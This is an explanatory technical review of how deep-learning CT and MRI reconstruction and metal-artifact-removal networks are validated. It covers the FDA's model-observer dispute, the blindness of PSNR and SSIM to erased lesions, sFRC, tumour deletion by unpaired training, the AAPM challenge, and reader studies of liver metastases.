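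There is some evidence that the algorithm itself works. Several laboratories ran it on the same simulated images, and the FDA's version gave results in the expected range. The FDA also used the algorithm in a simulated trial of two kinds of breast X-ray. The findings agreed with those of a clinical trial with human readers, but the simulated trial did not involve CT or reconstruction networks.

The phantom's background is uniform, and the FDA warns that a dose reduction established this way "does not transfer directly to clinical tasks on specific patients". The algorithm is also given each disk's expected location and does not search the image, so a false disk drawn elsewhere in the cylinder would not lower the network's score.

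### The dispute over the FDA's tool

Xin He, an FDA scientist, wants the agency to withdraw the tool. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, filed a complaint on He's behalf in August 2025 under the Information Quality Act. PEER's *Information Quality Act Demand for Correction* (2025) calls the channelized Hotelling observer unfalsifiable and unreliable.

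The FDA (2026) refused in a letter of 4 May, saying that manufacturers use the tool voluntarily, that reviewers weigh the results along with other evidence, and that the tool "alone is insufficient to make patient or disease specific claims". It added that scientists have used such observers for more than two decades. The tool is in a catalogue of FDA laboratory methods, but the FDA has not qualified it as a medical device development tool, a status that requires evidence for a defined use.

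In June, PEER's *Request for Reconsideration of Agency Response to Demand for Correction* (2026) objected that the FDA had still not said what the tool is valid for. PEER says that manufacturers have used it to estimate dose reductions in more than 20 clearances, and that the cleared reductions range from about 50% to 80%, while postmarket studies generally support no more than 25% as safe. PEER is a party to the dispute, and the FDA's letter did not discuss these figures.

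PEER goes too far in comparing the method to pseudoscience, because a claim that an algorithm detects a certain disk with a certain accuracy is testable, and other laboratories have tested the algorithm. But it has a good point about labels. A radiologist who reads that a product allows a 70% lower dose will probably assume that patients' lesions remain visible at that dose. The FDA's own warning rules out that reading, and the liver study that Delfino and colleagues describe shows why it is unsafe.

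### PSNR and SSIM

Many developers skip the phantom and score their images against reference images. The two most common scores are peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM).

PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE). The computer subtracts the reference image from the processed one, squares the difference at each pixel and averages the squares. Then

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² ÷ MSE)

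where M is the largest possible pixel value. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.03, the PSNR is about 30.5 dB. Halving the mean squared error adds 3 dB.

SSIM compares the two images, x and y, in small windows:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) ÷ [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ measures how far the two images vary together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM responds to lost structure better than PSNR does, but it is still an average over all the windows in the image.

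Averaging causes the main problem with these scores. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, work out how much PSNR falls when a network erases a lesion. Suppose the lesion fills a fraction f of the brain, and the network's squared error is the same everywhere. If the network then erases the lesion, the squared error there becomes r times as large as elsewhere. The new average is

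MSE_new = f × r × MSE_old + (1 − f) × MSE_old = MSE_old × (1 + f(r − 1))

so PSNR falls by

10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)) dB

Mai and colleagues apply this to a small stroke of 100 mm³, a ball nearly 6 mm across. In a brain of 1.2 to 1.6 litres, f is between 0.00006 and 0.00008. They set r at 100, which makes the error inside the stroke ten times the usual size before squaring. PSNR then falls by 0.027 to 0.036 dB. Erasing a stroke five times as large lowers PSNR by only about 0.15 dB.

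These figures are calculated from a simple error model, and Mai and colleagues did not measure them on real reconstructions. The choice of r matters, but even at 1,000 the small stroke would lower PSNR by only about 0.3 dB. The result also depends on averaging over the whole brain. For the single slice through the middle of the stroke, with a brain area of 180 square centimetres, the same formula gives about 0.6 dB. A developer would have to know which slice to check, and even then might miss the drop, because PSNR had a standard deviation of 0.77 dB across the four brain scans that Kc and colleagues reconstructed with a U-Net.

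Mai and colleagues suggest that developers publish this figure next to their PSNR, for the smallest lesion they claim to preserve. It would take one line of arithmetic, and readers could see when a claimed improvement of 0.5 dB is no evidence that small strokes are preserved.

Scores that square the error discard its sign, so a faded lesion counts the same as a patch of extra brightness of equal size, although only the faded lesion could lead to a missed stroke. The scores also need a good reference image, and if the patient moved during the reference scan, the comparison is unreliable.

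### A lost lesion with a better score

Delfino and colleagues simulated a brain lesion that was visible with a quarter of the MRI data (fourfold acceleration) but lost with an eighth (eightfold), although the network's image still looked fit for diagnosis. The network's eightfold image, without the lesion, had a better root mean squared error (the square root of MSE, where lower is better) than the conventional fourfold image that still showed it. A developer who ranked the images by this score would have picked the one that could cause a missed diagnosis, and radiologists rating overall quality would also have passed it. Only checking for the lesion against the original image would have caught the error.

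The example involves one lesion in one image, so it does not show how often this happens. It is unlikely to be a fluke, though, because developers often train networks to minimise the same kind of error they later use to judge them. Such a network learns to get most pixels nearly right, which it can do while getting a small lesion wrong, because the lesion has very few pixels.

### How researchers have tested brain MRI networks

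Automated image scores would be more useful if researchers had shown that they agree with radiologists' findings. Mai and colleagues looked for such evidence in 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction, selected from more than 27,000 records. Only 18 studies (6.8%) recorded both a fidelity score such as PSNR and an assessment by human readers on the same data. None reported how closely the rankings from a score matched radiologists' diagnostic assessments, and none used a model observer.

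The true number of studies with both is probably higher than 18. Mai and colleagues took most of their information from titles, abstracts and index terms, where authors do not always mention a routine score. By this method, only 84 of the 263 studies reported a pixel-based score, which they concede is implausible. They checked the reader studies, but not the scores, against the full papers. They also could not obtain 81 papers that might have qualified, and among recent studies, reader assessments were more common in those behind journal subscriptions (52%) than in the rest (15%). Their search terms did not include the names of model observers, so they may have missed studies that used them.

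Even if the real figure were several times as high, most studies would still lack the comparison. The test data are a separate problem. The studies named 11 public datasets, none of them built around acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. Many of the datasets contained healthy volunteers. A scan without a stroke cannot show whether a network would erase one, so a developer could score highest on all 11 datasets without learning anything about that risk.

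Among the four largest families of methods, studies of generative methods were the most likely to mention hallucinations or unstable results (39%), but only 11% of them used readers. None of the 17 studies of self-supervised methods used readers.

### Scanning Fourier ring correlation

Kc and colleagues at the FDA designed a score, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), to detect small local errors. It compares a processed image with a reference image one small patch at a time, so accurate anatomy elsewhere does not mask an error.

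Within each patch, sFRC compares patterns of different fineness separately. Very coarse patterns nearly always match, even when the network has invented something. Very fine patterns hardly ever match because they are mostly noise. Kc and colleagues found that hallucinations showed up in patterns of intermediate fineness.

The computer takes the Fourier transform of each patch, which breaks it into stripe patterns, and groups the patterns into rings of similar fineness. For each ring q it calculates

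FRC(q) = Σ F₁(k) F₂*(k) ÷ √( Σ|F₁(k)|² × Σ|F₂(k)|² )

F₁ and F₂ are the transforms of the processed patch and the reference patch, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers all the patterns k in the ring. The result is near 1 if both patches contain the same patterns in the same places and near 0 if they have little in common. It is usually high for coarse patterns and falls as the patterns get finer.

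sFRC uses two thresholds to decide whether to flag a patch. The FRC threshold is the level below which the patches no longer count as matching, and Kc and colleagues set it at 0.5 for CT. The hallucination threshold is a frequency. If the curve drops to the FRC threshold at or below that frequency, the patches stopped matching too early, and sFRC marks the patch with a red box.

To set the hallucination threshold, someone first marks patches that contain known hallucinations. If their curves cross the FRC threshold at x₁, x₂ and so on, then

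hallucination threshold = max(x₁, x₂, …) + ε

where ε is a tiny positive number. This is the lowest setting that flags all the marked patches. Raising it makes the test stricter. The size of the patches matters too. Kc and colleagues chose 64 × 64 pixels for CT because patches of 96 × 96 or more diluted the errors and patches of 32 × 32 or less caused too many false alarms.

#### Results for a CT super-resolution network

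The main test used a generative adversarial network that computes a full-resolution CT image from one with a quarter of the resolution. Kc and colleagues trained it on smooth images from six patients and tested it on 188 slices from the abdomen and legs of a seventh. They tested the slices in a smooth version and in a sharper version unlike the training images. Each version contained 12,032 patches.

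| Method | Flagged on smooth images | Flagged on sharp images |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 451 (3.7%) | 787 (6.5%) |
| Newer network | 502 (4.2%) | 901 (7.5%) |
| Simple interpolation, no training | 36.8% | 39.0% |

The first network therefore had about 75% more flagged patches on the unfamiliar images. Most of the increase probably comes from the network's lack of training on such images. Sharper images might be harder for any method to match, but simple interpolation did almost as well on them as on the smooth ones.

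The newer network's PSNR was higher than the first's by 3.2 dB on the smooth images and 2.3 dB on the sharp ones, yet sFRC flagged more of its patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra flags may be false alarms. One of the flagged errors in the first network's images was serious because the network had given a small area of fat the density of air, and radiologists look for even small pockets of air where there should be none.

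sFRC measures disagreement with the reference, so its percentages are not hallucination rates in the sense of plausible errors. It flagged more than a third of the patches in interpolated images, which are visibly blurred and would put a radiologist on guard. Kc and colleagues found that ordinary streaks, distortion and blur also trigger it, and they recommend other scores for errors that anyone can see. Someone still has to look at the flagged patches.

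#### Tuning on the test patient

Kc and colleagues set the thresholds for the CT test using five slices from the same patient on whom they then tested the network. With advice from an FDA medical officer, they marked three kinds of error in those slices: false plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted shapes. They calculated a hallucination threshold of 0.35 cycles per millimetre, then relaxed it to 0.33 because the lower value still caught all three kinds of error.

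Neighbouring CT slices look much alike, so a threshold that suits five slices from one patient will probably suit the rest of that patient's scan, but the experiment does not show that it would suit other patients. Kc and colleagues did find kinds of error they had not marked, including the false air, which is some evidence that the method does more than recognise its examples. The comparison between smooth and sharp images is also fairly reliable, since both sets show the same body and went through the same test. The individual percentages are much less reliable, and a manufacturer would need to set the threshold on one group of patients and report results from another.

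In a further experiment, Kc and colleagues showed how much sFRC's results depend on its settings. They tested a CT slice that a leading method had reconstructed from only 36 views. With a threshold of 0.33 and 64 × 64 patches, sFRC flagged nothing. With a threshold of 0.50 and smaller patches, it flagged several areas, and a medical officer confirmed errors there that included abnormal-looking bowel and a missing boundary between muscles. A manufacturer who can choose the settings could therefore report no flagged areas for an image with real errors. Kc and colleagues propose plotting the share of flagged patches across a range of thresholds, which would make that harder, but they have not yet checked such a curve against readers' findings.

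#### The MRI test

For MRI, Kc and colleagues set the thresholds using a null-space map, a kind of error map developed by Bhadra and colleagues. They tuned sFRC on one child's brain image and tested it on four others, a total of 196 patches. With conventional reconstruction, sFRC flagged 2 patches when given full data, 22 with half the data and 60 with a third. A U-Net given a third of the data had 43 flagged patches, fewer than conventional reconstruction from the same data but far more than conventional reconstruction from full data.

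In September 2025, the FDA added sFRC to its catalogue of laboratory tools, where developers can use it to test CT and MRI software before applying for clearance. According to the catalogue entry, the patches sFRC flagged overlapped fully with the errors on the null-space maps. Kc and colleagues report in their paper that the two mostly overlapped, that each method missed errors the other found, and that both missed some changes to the folds of the brain. The paper's account is more believable, and some of the agreement arose because they had tuned sFRC to match such a map.

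#### The need for a reference image

sFRC cannot run without a reference image of the same patient, made from full data with a conventional method. A hospital that buys a network to shorten its scans does not make the longer scan, so it has nothing to compare. The tool is therefore suited to development, where an engineer can take a complete scan, discard part of the data and see what the network does with the rest.

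Patient movement makes even this difficult. If a child moves throughout an MRI scan, the complete data are also faulty, and there may be no clean scan to use as the reference.

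## Checking artifact removal that was learned without clean images

Metal implants, like patient motion, leave a developer without a reference image. A hip implant or a dental filling normally stays in the body, so a scan of the same patient without it rarely exists. *Cone-Beam CT Image Quality Enhancement Using A Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) notes that surgeons later remove metal in only a few clinical situations. A second scan would also expose the patient to more radiation, and the body never lies in exactly the same position twice. Old scanners raise a similar problem, because a hospital cannot repeat a ten-year-old scan on a modern machine once the patient has changed.

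Metal spoils a CT image because it absorbs most of the X-rays that hit it. The few photons that get through give unreliable readings, and reconstruction spreads each bad reading along the ray's whole path, producing streaks. The traditional correction discards the readings from rays that crossed metal and replaces them by interpolating between neighbouring readings. A common refinement, normalised metal artifact reduction (NMAR), uses a rough map of the patient's tissues to make the interpolation more accurate.

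The loss of data is worst beside the implant. If a round piece of metal has radius R, the share of rays through a point at distance r from its centre that also cross the metal is

2 × arcsin(R/r) ÷ 180°

Of the rays through a point 1 mm from the 32 mm ball of an artificial hip, 78% also pass through the ball. The share is 42% at 10 mm and 16% at 50 mm. A correction program therefore has the least information next to the implant, where a surgeon looks for infection or bone loss.

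### Training without matched pairs

Many developers simulate the missing pairs of scans with and without artifacts. They insert virtual metal into a clean scan, compute the artifacts and train a network to recover the original. But simulated artifacts differ from real ones, and Drzewiecki, Hołowacz and colleagues describe this gap in *MAGGNet* as especially troublesome in three dimensions.

Training a network on noisy copies, as Noise2Inverse does, avoids simulation but works only for faults that change from one copy to the next, such as random noise. The streaks around an implant are much the same in every copy, so a network trained this way would learn to reproduce them.

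Unpaired translation uses real images of both kinds, from different patients. Chamika, Dhanapala and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Metal Artifact Reduction in Dental CBCT using Fine-tuned Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, applied it to dental CT. They took about 4,000 slices from a public collection, half with metal artifacts and half without. One network, G, turns a corrupted slice into a clean-looking one, and another, F, does the reverse. Two discriminators judge whether patches of the results look real. Training makes this total as small as possible:

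adversarial loss + 18 × cycle loss + 15 × identity loss

- The adversarial loss is high when the discriminators can tell computed slices from real ones.
- The cycle loss is the average difference between a slice and the version that returns after a trip through both networks, such as F(G(x)) for a corrupted slice x.
- The identity loss is the average change that G makes to a slice that is already clean, or F to one that already has artifacts.

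No term compares a corrected slice with the patient's true anatomy, which nobody has.

Diffusion models can make better use of the scan itself. Wen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Model Regularized Implicit Neural Representation for CT Metal Artifact Reduction*, started from a diffusion model that other researchers had trained on 927,802 artifact-free CT images, mostly of the chest and abdomen. Their method then corrects one slice at a time:

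1. The software marks everything brighter than 2,500 Hounsfield units as metal and discards the readings from all rays that crossed it.
2. A small, untrained network represents the slice. It receives a position and returns the brightness there. The software computes the readings that this slice would have given and adjusts the network until they match the readings it kept.
3. The software adds noise to the slice, and the diffusion model removes the noise in one step. The result resembles the slice but looks more like a clean CT scan.
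4. The software pulls the small network towards that result, then returns to step 2 with less noise. About 20 rounds take a minute and a half.

In mathematical terms, the method looks for the slice x that minimises

‖(1 − T)(Ax − y)‖² + R(x)

where T is 1 for rays that crossed metal and 0 for the rest, and the diffusion model supplies the penalty R. The first term is the usual check against the measurements, with the damaged rays switched off.

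Wen and colleagues also ran the method without the diffusion model on a simulated chest scan with two pieces of metal, and the vertebrae between them were missing from the image. With the diffusion model, the vertebrae appeared and PSNR rose by 2.12 dB. However, the kept rays carried little information about that region, so the vertebrae came largely from other people's anatomy. Everyone has vertebrae there, but most people have no metastasis in them, so a metastasis would be much harder to recover.

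### How a tumour can disappear

An unpaired network can lower its loss by deleting a tumour that is rare in the clean set. A rough calculation with the weights that Chamika and colleagues chose shows when this happens. Suppose a lesion is ten times as common among the slices with metal as among the clean ones. An ideal discriminator gives each patch the probability that it came from a real clean scan. This is 1/2 for an ordinary patch and 1/11 for a patch with the lesion, since the generator supplies ten such patches for every real one. The generator's penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.7 for the ordinary patch and 2.4 for the lesion patch, so deleting the lesion lowers the penalty by 1.7.

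The cycle loss discourages deletion. If F cannot restore the lesion, the penalty is 18 times the change in brightness, on a scale from −1 to 1. Deletion still lowers the total loss if the lesion differs from its surroundings by less than about 0.09, or 5% of the grey scale. On a scale that covers 4,000 Hounsfield units, that is roughly 190 units, and most soft-tissue tumours differ from their surroundings by far less. Real discriminators are less sharp than the ideal one, so actual networks may keep more lesions than this suggests. The identity loss offers little protection because it acts on G only through clean slices, which seldom contain the lesion.

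The cycle loss can also fail when G removes a lesion but leaves traces that are too faint for a person to see and still sufficient for F to restore it. The loss is then close to zero even though the radiologist cannot see the lesion.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave the first clear demonstration of such hallucination in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained networks to turn FLAIR brain MRI images into T1 images, using 1,700 slices from a synthetic dataset, half of them with tumours. For the unpaired method, CycleGAN, they kept the input set at 50% tumours and varied the share in the target set from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. They also trained two methods on matched pairs, for a total of 33 models, and tested them all on the same 300 slices.

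As the share of tumour images in the target set rose, a separate classifier labelled a larger share of CycleGAN's output as having tumours. The model trained on healthy targets removed tumours, and the one trained only on tumour targets added them to healthy brains. The test slices never changed, so the composition of the training set must have caused the difference. The classifier was right only 80% of the time and no doctor took part, but the same trend is visible in the images. Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret such images directly.

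Training on matched pairs reduced the problem but did not remove it. A network trained to minimise pixel-by-pixel error was the most reliable of the three, but it also failed on tumours when its training pairs contained none. The experiment tested translation between MRI types and used extreme sets, so it does not show how often artifact removal deletes tumours in practice. But the conditions for such deletions are common. Surgeons use screws to stabilise spines weakened by cancer, so patients with spinal metal probably have more tumours than the patients in a typical clean set.

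Recent papers disagree about the risk of training only on healthy anatomy. *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection* (2026) found that published methods trained this way damage some lesions more than others. It suggests that a large stroke cavity survives because it resembles a ventricle, a normal fluid space in the brain, while a pinpoint lesion resembles nothing healthy of its size and is replaced by the surrounding tissue. *MedForj* (2025), which describes a set of diffusion models for brain MRI, defends leaving visibly diseased brains out of the training data. It argues that the patient's measurements preserve a lesion whether or not the training data included any, and that a model trained on lesions may invent one when it fills a gap.

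Both positions can be right, depending on how well the scanner measured the region. Far from an implant, most rays still give usable readings, and a method that fits its image to them will usually keep a lesion. Right beside the metal, the software is mostly filling in missing data, and changing the mix of training images only changes which mistake is more likely. A pure image-to-image network, such as the dental one, has even less protection because nothing ties its output to the readings. Granstedt and colleagues write that when software converts one type of scan into another, hallucinations "must be expected" if the disease was absent from the training data.

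### Substitutes for the missing reference

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated artifacts on clean scans | Error against a known clean image | Failures on real artifacts, which are less regular |
| Inserted lesions | Whether lesions of known size and position survive | Kinds of lesion the tester did not think of |
| Phantom scanned with and without metal | Errors in size, brightness and the visibility of faint objects | Behaviour on real anatomy |
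| Repeat scans, such as before and after surgery | Errors in real tissue near real metal | Errors that look like surgical change or growth between scans |
| A second modality, such as MRI or ultrasound | Whether a suspected finding exists | Findings that only CT shows; metal also distorts MRI |
| Consistency with raw data | Changes that conflict with the undamaged rays | Errors that affect only the discarded rays |
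| Uncertainty maps | Places where repeated runs disagree | Errors that the model makes on every run |
| Comparison with the uncorrected image | Structures that were visible and have gone | Lesions that streaks hid from the start |

A method that does better than another on simulated metal artifacts can do worse on real scans. Wen and colleagues tested methods on 200 clean slices with ten simulated pieces of metal. For the smallest piece, a supervised network called InDuDoNet+ scored 46.48 dB and their own method scored 44.32 dB. But on a real dental scan, InDuDoNet+ erased parts of the teeth. The dental test also had weaknesses, because Wen and colleagues judged the results by eye, published no scores and computed the "raw" readings from the finished image. They did have an image of the same patient without the metal for comparison.

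Scans taken before and after surgery can also be compared. Health Imaging describes a study of patients who had CT scans before and after an operation that fuses the sacroiliac joint at the back of the pelvis. The researchers compared uncorrected images, images from Philips's O-MAR program and images from a learned method in six regions, and the learned method reduced artifacts more than O-MAR did. Brightness in a region of muscle can show that streaks have gone, but it would be the same if the network had erased a small lesion elsewhere in the muscle.

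The same weakness affects most streak scores. *In vitro assessment of CBCT metal artifact reduction algorithms*, a laboratory test on artificial jaw joints, found that correction cut an artifact index by 49.5% on average, and by 58.2% for the one AI-based program. Phantoms with known dimensions are more informative. In *Quantitative phantom‐based comparison of commercial CT metal artifact reduction algorithms*, Koo measured geometric errors below 5% with Canon's SEMAR and Siemens's iMAR, while O-MAR left substantial artifacts next to some metals. Accurate dimensions matter for planning radiotherapy, but they do not show that correction preserves faint lesions.

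An uncertainty map marks where the results differ when a generative model is run many times on the same scan. Iagaru and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated map can present a hallucination as a high-confidence feature. If a model has never seen a tumour beside an implant, every run may leave it out, and the map will show no uncertainty there. In *MGMAR*, Park and Jeon (2026) reconstructed a slice from the undamaged rays several times, starting from different random settings. The results fitted the rays about equally well yet differed substantially. Pre-training the network on matched pairs made the answer depend less on the starting point. That improves a product, but it adds no information to the scan. Part of the new agreement came from the training images, and an uncertainty map would not separate it from agreement that came from the patient.

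### What published evaluations measure

Chamika and colleagues tested their dental network on about 600 slices from patients it had not seen. With no clean reference, they calculated SSIM against the corrupted input, and the result was 0.91. A program that did nothing would score a perfect 1, and any successful correction must lower the score, so SSIM cannot distinguish removed streaks from removed anatomy here. They also reported that the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of the difference between two sets of images, fell from 207 to 157 relative to clean scans. Deleting a lesion that is rare in clean scans would also tend to reduce this distance. Experts found invented detail, including repetitive textures unlike real bone, in a small subset of slices with extreme data loss. Chamika and colleagues do not say how many slices this affected. They recommend review by a clinician, who would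 have little to check the invented bone against.

The largest comparison is a competition run by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). The organisers gave competitors 14,000 training cases made by adding virtual metal to real patient images. For the final test they placed realistic implants, such as hip prostheses and surgical clips, in images from Massachusetts General Hospital, so they knew what each slice looked like without metal. *AAPM CT metal artifact reduction grand challenge* (Haneda, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reports that 106 teams registered and 26 finished. Of the 26 finishers, 92% used deep learning, and more than 70% beat NMAR on the 29 test cases.

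Each entry received a score from 0 to 4 on eight measures, where 0 meant no relevant difference from the truth, 2 meant equal to NMAR and 4 meant no improvement. According to AAPM, the winner averaged 0.96 and the next two teams 0.98 and 0.99. Park and Jeon, who came second, later reached 0.89 with an improved method. These are real gains over NMAR, but a method can have a good average and still fail seriously on one measure. A method that scored 0.5 on seven measures and 4 on bone integrity would have averaged 0.94 and won the challenge.

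A more important limitation is that none of the competition's eight final measures shows whether a reader could still find a lesion, although the original announcement listed lesion detectability among the planned measures. The eight were pixel error, noise, sharpness, streak size, SSIM, the integrity of metal, the integrity of bone and the range of a proton beam used in radiotherapy. The competition was also limited to single slices, whereas hospital scanners usually collect a whole volume in a spiral.

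*Leveraging Image Editing Foundation Models for Data-Efficient CT Metal Artifact Reduction* (2026) notes that the images underlying the public data come mostly from DeepLesion, a collection that developers had already used to train several competing methods. A good score on slices held out from that data may partly reflect training on the same kinds of patient.

A smaller experiment, mostly by FDA scientists, comes closer to the clinical question. Vaishnav, Ghammraoui and colleagues (2020), in *CT metal artifact reduction algorithms*, simulated a head with iron fillings and implants, and added a faint disk 1 cm wide at the centre in half the images. They rotated the middle of the phantom to a random angle for each scan so that the test algorithm could not memorise one pattern of streaks. They made 1,000 images at each setting and tested whether a channelized Hotelling observer could detect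 the disk.

One study compared two simple corrections that differed only in how they located the metal. At the standard simulated dose, both made a simulated disk easier to find at every contrast. When the dose was varied, one correction made the disk harder to find than on the uncorrected image over a range of doses, because noise caused errors in locating the metal. The other raised the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve by up to 0.2. A company that tested only at the standard dose could have sold the faulty correction without discovering the problem. Neither correction used a neural network, and a simulated disk is much simpler than a tumour. But the same test would work equally well for a learned method, since it needs only the finished images.

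### Whether regulators treat unsupervised training differently

Neither the FDA nor the EU has a rule specific to unsupervised training, and both judge the finished device. Vaishnav and colleagues explain that the FDA often compares the artifact performance of a class II imaging device with that of its predicate. Conventional corrections from Canon, GE, Philips, Siemens and Hitachi all have 510(k) clearance. Vaishnav and colleagues also say the agency considers ratings by human readers unlikely to be sufficient evidence for specific claims of artifact reduction, especially numerical ones. That position applies however the developer built the software.

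In the EU, neither a device's class nor the AI Act's requirements for training data depend on whether the developer had matched pairs of images with and without artifacts. Rules for generative devices would cover only some unsupervised methods.

Judging the finished device is mostly sensible. Cohen and colleagues' pixel-error network was trained on matched pairs and still failed on tumours when its training images had none, so a special rule for unsupervised methods would not have applied to it. But a test of the finished device covers only the lesions the tester includes. The mix of cases in the clean training set indicates which lesions are at risk, and regulators could reasonably ask for this information with every application.

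### A validation plan for a hip implant

About 2.5 million Americans had an artificial hip in 2014, according to Vaishnav and colleagues. Suppose a company has trained an unpaired network to remove streaks from these patients' pelvic CT scans. Its evidence could easily resemble that in *Diagnostic value of a second-generation super-resolution deep learning–based reconstruction*, for which Takaishi, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) measured variation in the bladder, muscle and fat of 40 patients with hip implants and asked three radiologists for ratings. Such a study can show that images look better, but a claim about diagnosis needs more evidence.

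The company should first decide what a reader must be able to find, such as bone loss around the implant, a pocket of fluid beside the joint or an enlarged lymph node between two implants. It should set the pass marks before testing, then compare its network's output with the uncorrected image and with the output of a conventional correction already on sale.

**Training data.** Radiologists count these findings in samples of the clean and corrupted sets. The company then trains extra versions of the network, varying the share of clean slices that contain a lesion (for example, 0%, 5% and 20%). If the number of lesions that survive changes with that share, as it did for Cohen and colleagues, the network is partly copying the clean set, and the company should change the method before continuing.

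An engineer scans a pelvis phantom with and without removable implants, singly and in pairs, at several doses and body sizes. The metals should include cobalt-chromium and titanium, because the worst cobalt-chromium system in the jaw-joint test had more than twice the artifact index of the titanium one. A model observer looks for faint rods near the metal. Vaishnav and colleagues needed about 100 images to tell their methods apart when a disk was 3% denser than its background, and closer to 500 when it was 1% denser. At every setting on the label, the rods should be at least as easy to find in the corrected image as in the uncorrected one.

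**Inserted lesions.** The company takes raw scans of people without implants, from hospitals that supplied no training data. It adds a lesion to the readings and then adds the metal, so that the metal also corrupts the readings from rays that pass through the lesion. It tests 300 lesions in each of three zones: within 10 mm of the implant, from 10 to 50 mm, and beyond. If the network preserves all 300 lesions in a zone, the true rate of loss there is probably below 1%. Pooling the zones would let easy cases far from the metal hide failures next to it. The company also runs an equal number of scans without lesions to measure how often the network creates a false one.

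To test the software on real implants, the company can use patients who had a pelvic CT both before and after a hip replacement. Lymph nodes and bladder wall that the surgeon did not touch should look the same in both scans, apart from normal change. For tissue at the joint, the company can compare the corrected scan with what surgeons find when they replace a failed implant. Those patients have more disease than average, so this comparison is good for finding missed lesions but poor for estimating false alarms. Ultrasound can check for fluid in patients who do not need surgery.

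For every real scan, the software computes the readings that the corrected image would have produced and compares them with the raw data from rays that missed the metal. A large mismatch should block the corrected image, but a small one does not show that the image is safe.

Readers then interpret the scans with and without the correction. The product should always supply the uncorrected image, so a radiologist can look for anything missing from the corrected one. If the network passes in the outer zones but loses lesions within 10 mm of the metal, the company can still sell it with a narrower claim. The label should say that the software is not for judging tissue beside the implant, and the software should mark that area on the image.

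## Reader studies and clinical trials

The last step in the plan for hip implants is a reader study, in which radiologists interpret scans with and without the correction. Reader studies come closest to testing what matters to a patient, which is whether a doctor who sees the processed image reaches the right diagnosis. How close they come depends on the task researchers give the readers.

### Opinion scores

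In the cheapest design, radiologists rate images, usually from 1 to 5, for sharpness, noise or overall quality. Researchers then compare the average ratings or fit an ordinal mixed-effects model, which treats the ratings as ordered categories rather than measured amounts and accounts for some readers being stricter than others. The results show which images radiologists prefer.

Much of the evidence on prostate MRI comes from readers rating image quality. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* covers 33 studies, and in 29 of them readers rated the images, typically two readers per study. Only six studies of T2-weighted imaging, the main anatomical type of prostate scan, tested a clinical task. When the reviewers pooled the ratings of T2-weighted images, those reconstructed with deep learning scored about half a standard deviation higher,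 but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 1.39, so the true effect could be a loss of quality. The results also leaned towards favourable studies in a way that suggests some unfavourable ones were never published.

Radiologists often disagree about image quality. Mai and colleagues cite agreement scores of 0.457 and 0.386 among readers in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition between reconstruction methods. A score of 1 would mean identical rankings. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, one neuroradiologist rated scans of 80 people and preferred the accelerated images on several measures. A second rated 21 of the scans and saw no difference except a better signal-to-noise ratio in the standard images. Both gave high scores for how clearly the ventricles and white matter appeared, but those scores do not show whether they would have found a small stroke.

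### Detection studies and the liver

In a detection study, readers look for lesions, and researchers compare their answers with the best available reference standard. Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) ran the liver study that Delfino and colleagues use as a warning, *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*. They scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, each twice in one breath hold, the second time with 65% less radiation. They reconstructed the standard-dose scan with filtered back projection and the low-dose scan with a network. Three radiologists marked lesions, judged whether each was benign, and rated their own confidence and the quality of the images.

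The low-dose network images scored better than the standard images for quality (3.6 against 3.4) and contrast-to-noise ratio (3.9 against 3.5), but the radiologists found only 136 of the 161 lesions (34 of the 161 were benign) on them, against 159 on the standard images. They also classified fewer lesions correctly from the network images (108 against 129) and were less confident.

Most of the losses were lesions measuring 5 mm or less. The radiologists found 63 of these 65 lesions on the standard images and 47 on the network's. Subtraction suggests a smaller loss among larger lesions, from all 96 on the standard images to 89 on the network's, although Jensen and colleagues conclude that the network preserved detection of these lesions.

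Jensen and colleagues changed the dose and the reconstruction method together. Separating their effects would take four sets of images, with each dose reconstructed by each method. An earlier experiment from the same group suggests that the lower dose caused the misses. In *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT* (Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues, 2019), which did not use a neural network, readers found 252 of 260 lesions at the standard dose but only 212 with 54% less radiation.

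Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, made the full comparison. They scanned 44 people with liver metastases at three doses during one injection of contrast. The average scanner outputs were 14.2, 7.8 and 5.1 milligrays (mGy). They reconstructed every scan with a conventional iterative method and with GE's TrueFidelity network at its strongest setting. Two radiologists read the images in random order without knowing the dose or the method. The table shows the number of lesions that at least one radiologist found.

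| Lesions and method | Standard dose | Medium dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 mm (233), iterative | 185 | 130 | 102 |
| Up to 10 mm (233), network | 184 | 128 | 105 |
| 11 to 20 mm (115), iterative | 104 | 92 | 99 |
| 11 to 20 mm (115), network | 105 | 99 | 100 |

The network cut noise by 40% and raised the contrast-to-noise ratio by 67%, but at each dose the readers found almost the same number of lesions on its images as on the iterative images. Of the small lesions they had found at the standard dose, they missed about 30% at the medium dose and more than 40% at the low dose. Across the three doses, they marked 59 false lesions on the network's images and 64 on the iterative images.

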